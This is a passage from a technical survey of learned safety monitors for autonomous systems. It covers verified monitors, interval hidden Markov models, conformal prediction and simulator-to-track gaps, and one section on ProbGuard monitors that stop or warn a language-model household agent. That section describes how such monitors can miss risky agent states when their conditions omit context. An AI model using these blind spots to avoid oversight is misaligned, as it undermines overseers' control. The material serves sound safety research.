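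In all six cases, the monitor raised no alarm on at least one trace with a risk of 1.00, meaning that danger was practically certain under the model. The statistical guarantee allows such misses if they are rare. After 100,000 tests without an error, one can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 100,000 random traces reveal an error, and even a very dangerous trace can be rarer than that. On two groups of landing models, increasing the number of tests from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the false alarms but left the number of missed alarms unchanged.

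### How long the proof takes

The time for one check varied widely:

| Model | States in the monitor | Error sought | Maximum trace length | Time | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft, early monitor | 23 | missed alarm | 10 | 2 s | found |
| Landing aircraft, half-learned monitor | 203 | missed alarm | 10 | 59 s | found |
| Landing aircraft, final monitor | 394 | missed alarm | 10 | 1,257 s | none exists |
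| Refuelling robot, final monitor | 31 | missed alarm | 10 | 6 s | none exists |
| Icy road, three states | 2 | false alarm | 10 | at most 1 s | none exists |
| Icy road, three states | 2 | false alarm | 25 | 1,246 s | none exists |

Finding an error in an early monitor for the landing aircraft was quick. The search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to show that no trace is a counterexample.

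Van der Maas and Junges state that the check for the refuelling robot covered 10^22 traces, which appears to be too high. The robot's monitor receives one of 72 readings at each step, so there are at most about 3.8 × 10^18 traces of up to ten readings. That is still far too many to examine one by one, and the search took only six seconds.

For the icy road, by contrast, checking every trace would be faster than the search. The published risks for this three-state model, 0.10 without an alarm and 0.33 with one, match the icy road with a prediction horizon of one step. In that model, a dry reading never follows another dry one, so only 196,417 traces of up to 25 readings are possible. A simple program could calculate all their risks in seconds, while the search took more than 20 minutes. PAYNT is a general tool, and van der Maas and Junges suggest search methods tailored to this problem as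 future work.

The models are also much smaller than those for which Junges and colleagues calculated the risk of single traces in 2021. The largest HMM in the learning experiments had 470 states, while their largest MDP had 377,101.

### Size of the monitors and learning time

Each entry below gives the number of states in the learned monitor and the total learning time:

| Model | Sampling alone | ToVer, single threshold | ToVer, band |
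|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft, 256 states | 673; 4,104 s | 418; 24,792 s | 138; 14,361 s |
| Landing aircraft, 145 states | 320; 1,005 s (missed alarms) | 180; 3,556 s | 120; 1,717 s |
| Two robots, hidden direction, 397 states | 353; 1,406 s | 257; 12,712 s | 226; 6,062 s |
| Two robots, limited view, 385 states | 356; 4,797 s | 288; 3,209 s | 188; 2,511 s |
| Refuelling robot, 132 states | 31; 120 s | 31; 24 s | 33; 155 s |

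ToVer's monitors were up to five times smaller, mostly because of the band. Neither method was consistently faster. On one version of Snakes and Ladders, ToVer took 2 seconds and sampling alone took 301 seconds. On the landing models, sampling alone was faster wherever it finished, but on two of the largest it exceeded the limit of 24 hours or 15 GiB of memory. ToVer with a band produced verified monitors for those two in about 5 and 11 hours.

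Learning happens before the system goes into operation, so a few hours may be acceptable.

### Correct for this model, up to this length

ToVer's proof shows that, on every trace the HMM can produce up to the maximum length, the monitor raises an alarm if the risk is above the upper threshold and stays silent if it is below the lower one. PAYNT used exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot affect the result. If the real system behaves differently from the HMM, the proof does not cover it, which is why Skurka and colleagues later worked on learning the model itself.

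The limit on length is severe, since most of the benchmarks used traces of ten readings and the proof does not apply from the eleventh reading on. Beyond the limit, the monitor's output depends partly on an arbitrary choice in the learning procedure, because ToVer answers "safe" to every membership query about a trace that is too long. For the three-state icy road with a maximum length of three, ToVer learned a monitor with eight states, although two are enough. The two monitors can differ only on traces that are too long or impossible. If an operator kept the eight-state monitor running past the third reading, it might give no alarm on an icy road.

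Restarting the monitor every ten readings doesn't solve this in general, because the proof assumes the system begins in the model's initial state. The icy road is an exception because every dry reading shows the car is back in that state, so the monitor can restart then. A proof for ten readings then covers a drive of any length, provided no more than nine icy readings occur in a row. A landing aircraft has no such reading, since it returns to the start of its approach only if it goes around.

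## Learning the probabilistic model and refining it where it is uncertain, 2026

ToVer proves monitors correct for a hidden Markov model (HMM), but someone has to supply the model's probabilities. In February 2026, Skurka and colleagues, including van der Maas, Junges and Torfah, published a method that estimates these probabilities from simulated runs. Since a finite number of runs never gives exact values, the method learns an interval HMM, which has a range for each probability. The loop now refines the model instead of the monitor. If the ranges leave the risk of a trace too uncertain, the program simulates more runs of the same kind.

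### The highest risk within the ranges

An interval HMM has a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability and for the probability of starting in each state. It represents all the HMMs whose probabilities lie within these bounds. The monitor outputs the highest trace risk that any of them gives:

M(τ) = max R_H(τ), over all HMMs H within the intervals

In the icy road example, suppose the engineers know only that a car on dry road leaves the road with probability p, between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise moves onto ice. With a horizon of zero, the trace risk is p after "dry, icy" and (1 + 3p)/(2 + 2p) after "dry, icy, icy". Both increase with p.

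| Trace | Lowest risk | Highest risk (the monitor's output) |
|---|---|---|
| dry, icy | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| dry, icy, icy | 0.59 | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.25, this monitor raises an alarm at the first icy reading. That is a false alarm if p is really 0.1 and a correct one if p is really 0.3.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor is cautious if the true HMM lies within the intervals. In that case, the true HMM is one of the models over which the monitor takes the maximum, so the maximum cannot be lower than the true trace risk. Ensuring that the intervals contain the true HMM is harder than proving this result.

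To calculate the output, they use the restart method from 2021 and treat each probability known only to lie within an interval as a choice in a Markov decision process (MDP). The computation time still grows only polynomially with the length of the trace.

The result can be higher than the definition requires. The restart method copies the model once for each reading, and the published description does not require a transition to have the same probability in every copy. For example, suppose danger arises only if a robot first stays in place and then moves, and its probability of staying is between 0.1 and 0.9. If that probability is a fixed p, the probability of danger is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If it can change from 0.9 at the first step to 0.1 at the second, the probability of danger is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The monitor is still conservative, and it also covers systems whose probabilities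 drift within the intervals.

### Updating an interval

During training, the simulator reveals the true states, so the learner only has to count how often the system was in each state and how often each possible next state followed. Learning an HMM from observations alone is harder, and Skurka and colleagues point out that the usual algorithm, Baum-Welch, depends heavily on its starting values.

The user must list the system's states and the possible moves between them, for instance from the laws of motion. The learner includes the sensor's reading in the state and learns its probabilities like any others, so sensor noise needs no separate treatment.

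The rule for updating the intervals comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Each interval [L, U] has a lower and a higher strength, which express how many samples it is worth. Suppose the system has since been in the state another N times, and k of those times it made the move in question. The new bounds are

L′ = (n·L + k) / (n + N) and U′ = (n·U + k) / (n + N)

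Here n is the higher strength if the new data agree with the current intervals and the lower strength if they conflict. For the lower bound, the data conflict if at least one possible next state occurred less often than its lower bound allows. For the upper bound, they conflict if at least one occurred more often than its upper bound allows. After the update, the learner adds N to both strengths.

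As an example, take a state with two possible next states. Each transition starts with the interval [0.01, 0.99] and strengths of 5 and 10, the strengths that Suilen and colleagues used in their experiments. In the first 100 visits, the system makes the move in question 30 times. This agrees with the wide starting intervals, so n is 10:

- L′ = (10 × 0.01 + 30) / 110 = 0.274
- U′ = (10 × 0.99 + 30) / 110 = 0.363

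The strengths are now 105 and 110. In the next 100 visits, the system makes the move only 10 times. The frequency of 0.10 is below the lower bound of 0.274, and the other move's frequency of 0.90 is above its upper bound of 0.726. Both bounds therefore use the lower strength, 105:

- L′ = (105 × 0.274 + 10) / 205 = 0.189
- U′ = (105 × 0.363 + 10) / 205 = 0.235

The new interval lies entirely below the old one. Suilen and colleagues consider this an advantage of the rule, because an interval that misses the true probability can still move to include it later.

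The special treatment of conflicts contributed little to this move. With the higher strength, the interval would have been [0.191, 0.238]. Skurka and colleagues describe the lower strength as a more conservative reaction to surprising data, but here it made the interval slightly narrower and its upper bound slightly lower. With more than two possible next states, only one of the bounds may switch to the lower strength, and the interval can then widen. The two strengths always differ by 5, so the choice between them matters little after 10,000 samples, when they are 10,005 and 10,010.

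Unlike the original, the formula printed in the 2026 paper compares the frequency of every next state with the bounds of a single transition, instead of with the bounds of its own transition. This makes no difference in the example. But if the second batch had again contained 30 moves in 100, the other move's frequency of 0.70 would be above 0.363. Under the printed rule this would wrongly count as a conflict, and the upper bound would be 0.3321 instead of 0.3329. The change is probably a slip in the notation, and its effect would be small in any case. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the same intervals to block unsafe actions while a system learns by trial and error, and prints the rule in its original form.

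### Sampling where the risk is uncertain

If the learner just simulated one run after another, it would soon know the probabilities of common moves very precisely and those of rare moves hardly at all. The refinement loop directs the simulations to where they are needed:

1. The program samples traces from the system and calculates the lowest and the highest risk of each under the current interval HMM. The difference between the two is the trace's risk gap.
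2. If the average gap is below a limit set in advance, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, the program takes the traces whose own gap is above the limit and cuts each at eleven points, from the very beginning to the end, in steps of a tenth.
4. For each cut, it draws a state in which the system could be after those readings, weighted by the model's probabilities, and starts new simulations there.
5. The learner updates the intervals with the new runs, and the loop returns to step 1. The traces with wide gaps stay in the test set, together with newly sampled ones.

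On the icy road with p between 0.1 and 0.3, the gap is 0.20 after "dry, icy" and 0.14 after "dry, icy, icy". Both gaps come from the same uncertain move, so the most useful new simulations start on dry road.

Skurka and colleagues also tried a variant that first checks whether a gap is wide because the model is uncertain about how the system reached its current state or about what will happen next. The program calculates the lowest and highest risk of one state that the trace could have led to. If these are far apart, it simulates from the end of the trace, and otherwise from the beginning. The variant was only marginally better on average.

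Targeted sampling does not distort the model the way returned counterexamples distorted the training data in the 2022 loop, because the learner estimates only what happens next from a given state. In an HMM, this does not depend on how the system reached that state, so a simulation that starts in a rare state gives the same frequencies as one that reaches it by chance.

The simulator must be able to start in any chosen state. This is impossible with a car on a real road, and Brorholt and colleagues avoid this requirement because they want their method to work on real systems.

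Skurka and colleagues call the check in steps 1 and 2 a conformance test, but it measures only the uncertainty in the model's risk values and does not compare those values with what happens to the system. A model with narrow intervals around the wrong probabilities passes. The check also limits only the average gap, so individual gaps can be large. With a limit of 0.01, one trace in a hundred could have a gap of 0.9 if the others had none. A comparison with outcomes would be easy to add, because the outcomes are visible in the simulator. For example, a tester could take fresh runs in which the monitor's output was near 0.2 and count how many ended in danger.

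### Why caution is not assured

Skurka and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data tends to infinity, the intervals converge to the true probabilities and the monitor converges to the ideal monitor. The proof assumes that the learner's list of states is correct. For the refinement loop, it also assumes that the limit on the average gap is zero, which the loop would normally never reach. With any higher limit, the loop can stop after a finite number of samples, and the theorem does not apply to the monitor it returns.

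A calculation from the update rule shows what can go wrong. If all the data arrive in one batch and agree with the starting interval of [0.01, 0.99], the width of the new interval is

width = 10 × 0.98 / (10 + N)

The width therefore shrinks like 1/N. The measured frequency, however, typically differs from the true probability p by √(p(1 − p)/N), which shrinks only like 1/√N. With more data, the interval becomes narrower much faster than its position becomes accurate. For a true probability of 0.3:

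| Samples | Width of the interval | Typical sampling error | Chance that the interval contains the true value | Chance that the upper bound is not too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 95% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.046 | 64% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 24% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 8% | 56% |

After 10,000 samples, the interval nearly always misses the true value, but only slightly. If the move leads to danger, the interval's upper bound is too low almost half the time. More data make the monitor more accurate but less reliably cautious.

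The lemma requires every interval in the model to contain its true probability. Even with ten states like the one in the example, each visited 100 times, this happens in about 1% of cases. The models in the experiments have between 502 and 152,170 transitions, so this condition will almost never hold for a learned model. The monitor can still be cautious without it, because intervals that are too pessimistic in some places may outweigh those that are too optimistic elsewhere.

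*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), which uses these intervals, also acknowledges that they are not guaranteed to contain the true model, but adds that they have been tighter in experiments while remaining sound. Suilen and colleagues found that their predictions were generally conservative, with some exceptions.

Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which Suilen and colleagues offer as an alternative, do have a guarantee for finite data. For a single transition with 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, such an interval extends 0.016 to either side of the measured frequency, more than 30 times as wide as the one in the table. If the guarantee has to cover a model with 8,667 transitions at once, the margin grows to 0.027. Brorholt and colleagues tried both kinds and found that the Hoeffding intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful, because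 they need more data. Skurka and colleagues report no monitor built on Hoeffding intervals, so it is unknown how well a cautious monitor with this guarantee would perform.

### Tests on models with known probabilities

To find out how close the learned monitors come to the ideal one, Skurka and colleagues used models whose true probabilities they knew but did not give to the learners. Most are larger versions of the benchmarks from 2021 and 2025:

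| Model | States | Transitions | Trace length | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and Ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| Two robots, smaller | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| Two robots, larger | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Landing aircraft, small | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Landing aircraft, large | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
| Landing aircraft, large, with a more detailed noise model | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

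They ran each method ten times per model and tested the monitors on 500 traces, or 200 for the two largest models. For four of the models they added a coarse variant, in which the learner did not receive some of the system's variables.

The first comparison was with two model-free methods, a simple regression and a neural network combined with conformal prediction, which learn to predict risk directly from the observations. Both received the largest number of samples that the refinement loop had used. The table gives each monitor's rates of missed and false alarms, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Even the ideal monitor has a high miss rate by this measure, because it rarely raises an alarm at thresholds near 1.

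| Monitor | Landing aircraft, small: missed / false | The same, coarse: missed / false | Snakes and Ladders, coarse: missed / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% / 16.4% | 71.3% / 16.7% | 68.9% / 4.3% |
| Interval HMM | 71.3% / 17.4% | 67.5% / 19.7% | 67.1% / 5.3% |
| Regression | 74.8% / 16.5% | 75.4% / 17.2% | 86.6% / 6.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 38.3% / 50.3% | 31.7% / 59.1% | 50.6% / 49.3% |

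The interval HMM came closest to the ideal miss rate in all three cases and erred slightly toward caution. The regression missed more alarms than the ideal monitor, and far more in Snakes and Ladders. The conformal monitor missed the fewest, but only because it also raised alarms on about half of the safe traces. Skurka and colleagues attribute these false alarms to its design, which assumes a system without random moves. It is therefore a weak baseline here, and the result does not show how a conformal method designed for random systems would have performed.

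The interval HMM also had more information than the model-free methods, although all received the same number of samples. It learned from the true states and a correct list of possible moves between them, and it could choose where new simulations started. The model-free methods need none of this, so they can work with a black box such as TaxiNet, where nobody could list the states of the camera images and the neural network or the moves between them. They also run quickly once trained. If engineers can write down a reasonably complete state space, the results favour the interval HMM. If they can't, a model-free monitor may be the only option, but the comparison does not include the decision trees or temporal-logic formulas from the earlier studies.

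### Plain HMMs and the price of caution

The second comparison was with ordinary HMMs, which use the measured frequencies as if they were exact. On the smaller robot model, the plain HMM matched the ideal monitor's average rates almost perfectly:

| Monitor | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 76.1% | 17.0% |
| Plain HMM | 76.1% | 17.1% |
| Interval HMM | 70.6% | 21.4% |

However, the plain HMM underestimated the risk of almost half the traces, as one would expect if its errors fall evenly above and below the true risk. The interval HMM overestimated the risk of nearly all of them, but its false-alarm rate was about four percentage points higher. This pattern was typical. Among the models that the methods learned successfully, the only clear exception was the coarse version of Snakes and Ladders.

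These results don't contradict the calculation above. The overestimates probably come from moves that the learner has seen only a few times, whose intervals are still wide. With ten samples, the upper bound in the table is never too low. Skurka and colleagues observe that rarely visited states keep wide intervals for a long time. If training continued until every move had thousands of samples, there would probably be more underestimates, though very small ones.

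Most of the plain HMM's underestimates were also small. To show that they can be large, Skurka and colleagues built a model with fifteen sections, each harder to reach than the one before. In the last sections, the plain HMM had so few samples that it assigned low risk to some very dangerous traces, while the intervals stayed wide and produced high risk values.

Suppose the system has been in a state three times and never moved from there into danger. The measured frequency of that move is 0, so the state counts as safe in a plain HMM. The interval rule, starting from [0.01, 0.99] with strengths of 5 and 10, gives an upper bound of 0.62 on the probability of moving into danger. The intervals therefore offer real protection in rare situations like this one, even without a formal guarantee.

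A monitor that uses a plain HMM can also misjudge the risk if it simplifies the calculation. Skurka and colleagues mention an earlier monitor by Babaee and colleagues that tracked only the most likely hidden state. On the icy road, the most likely state after "dry, icy" is ice, so such a monitor would output a risk of 0 even though one car in ten is off the road.

### How much refinement helped

Skurka and colleagues compared the refinement loop with a learner that used the same intervals but sampled without guidance. They measured the average difference between each monitor's output and the ideal monitor's. The loop was closer to the ideal at the end of training in all cases, but by very different amounts:

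| Model | Distance without refinement | Distance with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots, larger, coarse | 0.075 | 0.047 |
| Landing aircraft, small | 0.014 | 0.012 |

On the coarse robot model, the loop reached the other learner's final accuracy after exploring about two thirds as many states. It also lowered the average false alarm rate from 15.3% to 12.2%, compared with 8.0% for the ideal monitor. On the landing model, the two monitors were nearly the same. Skurka and colleagues do not establish when refinement is worth using. The results may differ between the models because guidance helps most when unguided runs rarely reach the uncertain states, but the experiments did not test this.

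The clearest improvement came on a coarse model. The convergence proof does not apply to such a model, and neither does the argument that targeted sampling leaves the probabilities undistorted. If the learner's states omit something important, what happens next can depend on how the system reached its current state, so the choice of starting points can affect the measured frequencies.

### Missing variables and large models

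More data cannot make up for a missing variable. For example, a ground vehicle may tend to keep moving once it has started. A model that includes the vehicle's position but not whether it is moving gives moving and stopped vehicles the same average chance of advancing at the next step. If the readings show the vehicle advancing step after step, the true risk is higher than the model's estimate. More samples only narrow the interval around the average, so the risk gap shrinks and the refinement loop stops, although the model is still wrong.

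This may be what happened in the coarse version of Snakes and Ladders, where the interval HMM clearly underestimated the risk of some traces, though fewer than the plain HMM did. The coarse version of the small landing model erred the other way, producing more unnecessary alarms than the full version. Skurka and colleagues conclude that identifying the relevant variables is important, but the loop cannot detect when one is missing.

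None of the methods learned a reasonable monitor on the large landing models. Training with the more detailed noise model did not finish within twelve hours, so Skurka and colleagues could report results only for the coarse variant, and the monitors they did obtain were all far from the ideal one. They suspect that the limits on the average gap were too high and that dangerous paths were too rare in these models. Refinement still brought the monitors somewhat closer to the ideal, and the interval HMM overestimated rather than underestimated the risk, but they draw no strong conclusions.

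The largest model on which the method worked therefore had 2,161 states, compared with 470 for the largest HMM in ToVer's learning experiments. Unlike the monitors from those experiments, the 2026 monitors come without a proof. They also have to store the whole model on board and calculate the risk while the system runs.

For that model, Skurka and colleagues measured these times:

| Method | Training | One risk value |
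|---|---|---|
| Interval HMM with refinement | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Interval HMM without refinement | 220 s | not given separately |
| Plain HMM | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal prediction (trained on a graphics processor) | 345 s | 1.6 ms |

The cautious monitor takes about eleven times as long to reach each verdict as one using a plain HMM. Twenty milliseconds is still fast enough for many vehicles, and Skurka and colleagues did not try to optimise it. But the test used traces of only twelve readings, and the unrolled model grows with every new reading. A monitor that runs for hours would have to discard old readings or update the risk with less computation.

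### Markov chains for language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, applies a simpler kind of learned model to software agents in which a language model chooses the actions. In one example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. Experts describe each situation by a few yes/no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state, and the program counts the moves between states in recorded runs to build a Markov chain, which unlike an HMM has no hidden states. During operation, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

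The household experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older language model from OpenAI, and 30 recorded runs per task:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent if the chance of staying safe is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent at the same threshold | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent prevented nearly all violations, but at least 87% of the runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's instructions so that the agent could revise its plan, unsafe runs fell by about two thirds and the agent kept most of its usefulness.

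Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on the safe runs and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. The earliest warning they report came 38.66 seconds before a violation, with a threshold of 0.7, but every safe run also triggered an alarm at that threshold.

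The analysis includes a PAC guarantee for the learned chain, but the tested monitors do not have it because each learned from only 30 runs. Estimating the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would require between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving tasks, and a stronger guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and 100,000. Unlike an interval HMM, the chain keeps a single value for each probability, so a small sample does not make the monitor more cautious.

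Wang and Wei acknowledge that the guarantee would not cover a poor choice of conditions. This matters especially for a language-model agent, because its next action can depend on anything in its instructions and history. Two agents may both be in the kitchen with the stove on, but only one has just been asked to fetch a parcel from the porch. If the conditions don't include the request, the monitor assigns both agents the same risk.

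## When the world differs from the test data, 2020 to 2026

Every guarantee so far depends on where the traces come from. A random test covers traces from the same simulator, ToVer's proof covers the HMM it is given, and an interval HMM is guaranteed to be cautious only if its intervals contain the true probabilities. A real road matches none of these models exactly. Most experiments that measure the effect of this mismatch test the systems being monitored, and only a few test the monitors.

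### When a rare condition becomes common

Suppose a monitor is right on every trace from clear weather and wrong on half of the foggy ones. In the simulator, 2% of traces are foggy, so the monitor's error is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. If the cars drive in a region where 20% of traces are foggy, the error is 0.20 × 0.5 = 10%. On a day of continuous fog, it is 50%. The test result was correct for the mix of weather in the test, but the error rises when that mix changes, even if the simulator reproduces fog perfectly.

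If no kind of trace becomes more than c times as common, the error can grow by at most the same factor:

error in operation ≤ c · error in the test

In the example, fog became ten times as common. All the monitor's errors occur in fog, so its error also rises tenfold, the most this bound allows. Another bound uses the share of traces that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. Here 18 traces in 100 change from clear to foggy, so the error can rise by at most 18 percentage points. This second bound is looser, but it also covers conditions that the simulator left out. If 5% of real traces involve snow and the simulator never produced any, the error can rise by up to 5 percentage points.

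Developers can prepare for a new mix of conditions by testing each condition separately. Once they know that the error is 0% in clear weather and 50% in fog, they can calculate the overall error for any climate. A random sample of 299 traces contains only about six foggy ones, so they would have to simulate fog deliberately.

This works only if simulated fog affects the sensors as real fog does. If it doesn't, the same readings carry a different risk on the road than in simulation, as in the icy-road example when the car leaves a dry stretch with probability 3/10 instead of 1/10. Adjusting the mix of simulated traces cannot correct this difference, and detecting it requires data from the real system.

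### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether dangers found in a simulator also occur with a real vehicle. They used Scenic and VerifAI, the tools that later supplied the training runs for monitors. They tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source self-driving system, at the GoMentum Station track in California, and built a three-dimensional copy of part of the track from laser scans and photographs.

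In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. Test cases differ in when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate. The safety rule requires the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The car broke this rule in 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases.

Fremont and colleagues selected seven cases for the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road:

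| Outcome in the simulator | Test cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and similar only to safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe at the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe at the track. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. The simulated outcomes were clearly related to those at the track. If they were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would have a probability below 1%, treating the runs as independent.

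The rates themselves are much less certain. With 95% confidence, the true recurrence rate for the unsafe cases is between about 24% and 91%, and the share of unsafe runs among the safe cases could be as high as 28%. More runs would have taken a lot of work. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, the 299 runs needed to claim at most 1% error would take twelve half-days at a single intersection.

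Fremont and colleagues did not test a monitor, but their results indicate how one that learns from simulated outcomes would perform on the track. A monitor that raised an alarm in exactly the test cases that were unsafe in the simulator would make no errors there. On the track, three of its eight alarms would have been false, and it would have missed one of the six dangerous runs. A real monitor might do better, because it reads the sensors during each run and can react when one run of a test case differs from another.

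These differences were large. In the dangerous run that this monitor would have missed, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator. In two more runs of the same case, it came no closer than 5.73 and 6.36 metres. Fremont and colleagues attribute the near miss to Apollo's planning software, which in several runs switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

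### Measuring the distance between a model and reality

So far, conformance testing has meant checking that a device gives the same outputs as its design. Conformance can also mean a bound on the distance between a model's behaviour and the real system's. Fremont and colleagues measured this distance with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two trajectories in space and time. Two trajectories that differ by 1 metre at a single point have a distance of 1, as do two identical trajectories that run 1 second apart.

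A bound of this kind would let a guarantee carry over from the simulator to the road. In the simplest case, the pedestrian moves exactly as simulated, and the real car is never more than δ metres from where the simulated car is at the same moment. Then, at every moment,

real distance to the pedestrian ≥ simulated distance − δ

If the simulated car stays more than 2.5 + δ metres away, the real car stays more than 2.5 metres away.

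To carry a monitor's guarantee over from simulation to the real system, the developer has to allow for δ twice. First, the labels need a margin, so every simulated run that comes within 2.5 + δ metres counts as unsafe. Second, because real sensor readings differ from simulated ones, the monitor has to raise an alarm on every trace that the real system could produce while staying within δ of an unsafe simulated run. A monitor built this way misses no alarms on the real system, but these allowances cause false alarms.

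For four of the track runs, Fremont and colleagues worked out what had actually happened, set the simulator to match, and repeated each simulation five times. The average Skorokhod distance between the real and simulated cars ranged from 5.05 to 10.88. With δ = 5 metres, the developer would have to label every simulated run that comes within 7.5 metres as unsafe. That includes all seven test cases, whose minimum distances were at most 5.95 metres, so the monitor would raise an alarm in every one. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Even the 5 metres would not be a true bound, because it is an average from a few runs, and a guarantee needs a limit that holds for every run.

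The distances were only 0.90 to 1.39 when averaged over a whole trajectory instead of taken at the worst point. The simulation was therefore close most of the time, but a safety guarantee depends on the worst moment. Part of the difference arose because Apollo or its connection to the simulator did not behave identically each time, not because of the simulator's model of the track. Repeated simulations of the same case differed from one another by 1.11 to 3.67 on average.

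### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction needs neither a model of the system nor a distance from one. It sets the alarm threshold from examples. Suppose a developer has collected N unsafe runs and given each a score for how safe it looked at the moment when the alarm was due. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score is no higher than the k-th. For a new unsafe run,

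P(alarm) ≥ k / (N + 1)

If the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. To keep the miss rate at or below ε, the developer sets k to (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 50 unsafe runs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, k is 46, and the monitor catches at least 46/51, or 90.2%, of unsafe runs. Fifty runs cannot support a permitted miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%. A permitted miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe runs.

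A random test needs 299 unsafe traces for the same limit at 95% confidence. Conformal prediction needs fewer because it limits only the average miss rate over all the sets of runs that the developer might have collected. The standard version sets the threshold using runs that the monitor was not trained on. About one in nine sets of 50 such runs produces a monitor that misses more than 15% of unsafe runs, even though the average is below 10%. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. In the 2026 experiments with interval HMMs, the conformal monitor raised alarms on about half of the safe traces.

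Exchangeability holds if all the runs are independent draws from the same distribution. It fails, for example, if the developer collects the runs in summer and the car drives in winter. Conformal prediction is often described as distribution-free because the distribution can have any shape, but it must be the same in operation as it was when the runs were collected.

Some versions still give a guarantee after a limited shift, as the two bounds from the fog example show. If at most a share Δ of the unsafe runs changes, the miss rate is at most ε + Δ. If no kind of unsafe run becomes more than c times as common, the miss rate is at most c · ε. A developer who wants a miss rate of at most 10% even if some kinds of unsafe run become ten times as common can set the threshold for 1%, which takes 99 unsafe runs and causes more false alarms. If the developer knows how much more common each condition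 has become, weighting the old scores accordingly restores the guarantee without so large a margin. But somebody has to supply Δ, c or the weights, and simulator data alone cannot show how much the simulator differs from the road.

### A flight-testing study in simulation

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour nobody knows yet. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed a monitor that signals when the pilot should break off a manoeuvre. In their example, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run is unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity, and the alarm should sound 0.25 seconds before that.

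The monitor reads the last three measurements of quantities such as roll rate and sideways acceleration. A linear formula predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds later. The monitor then compares this prediction with stored examples:

score = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²

A low score means that the predicted state resembles earlier dangerous ones. Conformal prediction determines how low the score must be for an alarm.

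All the data in this study came from simulated flights, using a linear model supplied by members of the US Air Force's test pilot school and random values for the aircraft's unknown parameters. Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, each time from a new set of 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 trajectories. The measured miss rate stayed below the permitted rate throughout. The monitor also raised fewer alarms on safe runs than all the alternatives except a simpler monitor that applied the known acceleration limit directly to the predicted state. The comparison with stored examples is therefore more useful where no such simple limit exists, for instance if safety depends on a long structural calculation.

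The test runs came from the same random model as the examples, which guaranteed exchangeability, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not test that assumption. The guarantee applies to a real flight only if the aircraft's true parameters are effectively another random draw from the simulated range. Even then, it is an average over all the aircraft in that range, so a monitor with a 10% miss rate could fail every time on one aircraft in ten and work on the rest. A quarter of a second also gives a pilot very little time to respond.

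### Monitors tested on patients' data

In an artificial pancreas, a controller reads a diabetes patient's blood glucose and adjusts an insulin pump. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues built monitors that check the controller's commands before the pump carries them out. Experts write the rules but leave the thresholds blank, and a program learns the thresholds from recorded runs, including runs in which the researchers deliberately introduced faults into the controller. Under one rule, keeping the insulin rate unchanged is unsafe when the patient's glucose is below target and falling while the insulin still active in the body is above a threshold and not falling.

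Their simulations include two comparisons that measure the effect of a shift directly. In the first, the monitors learned with or without examples of faults. In the second, they learned from the patient they would watch or from other patients:

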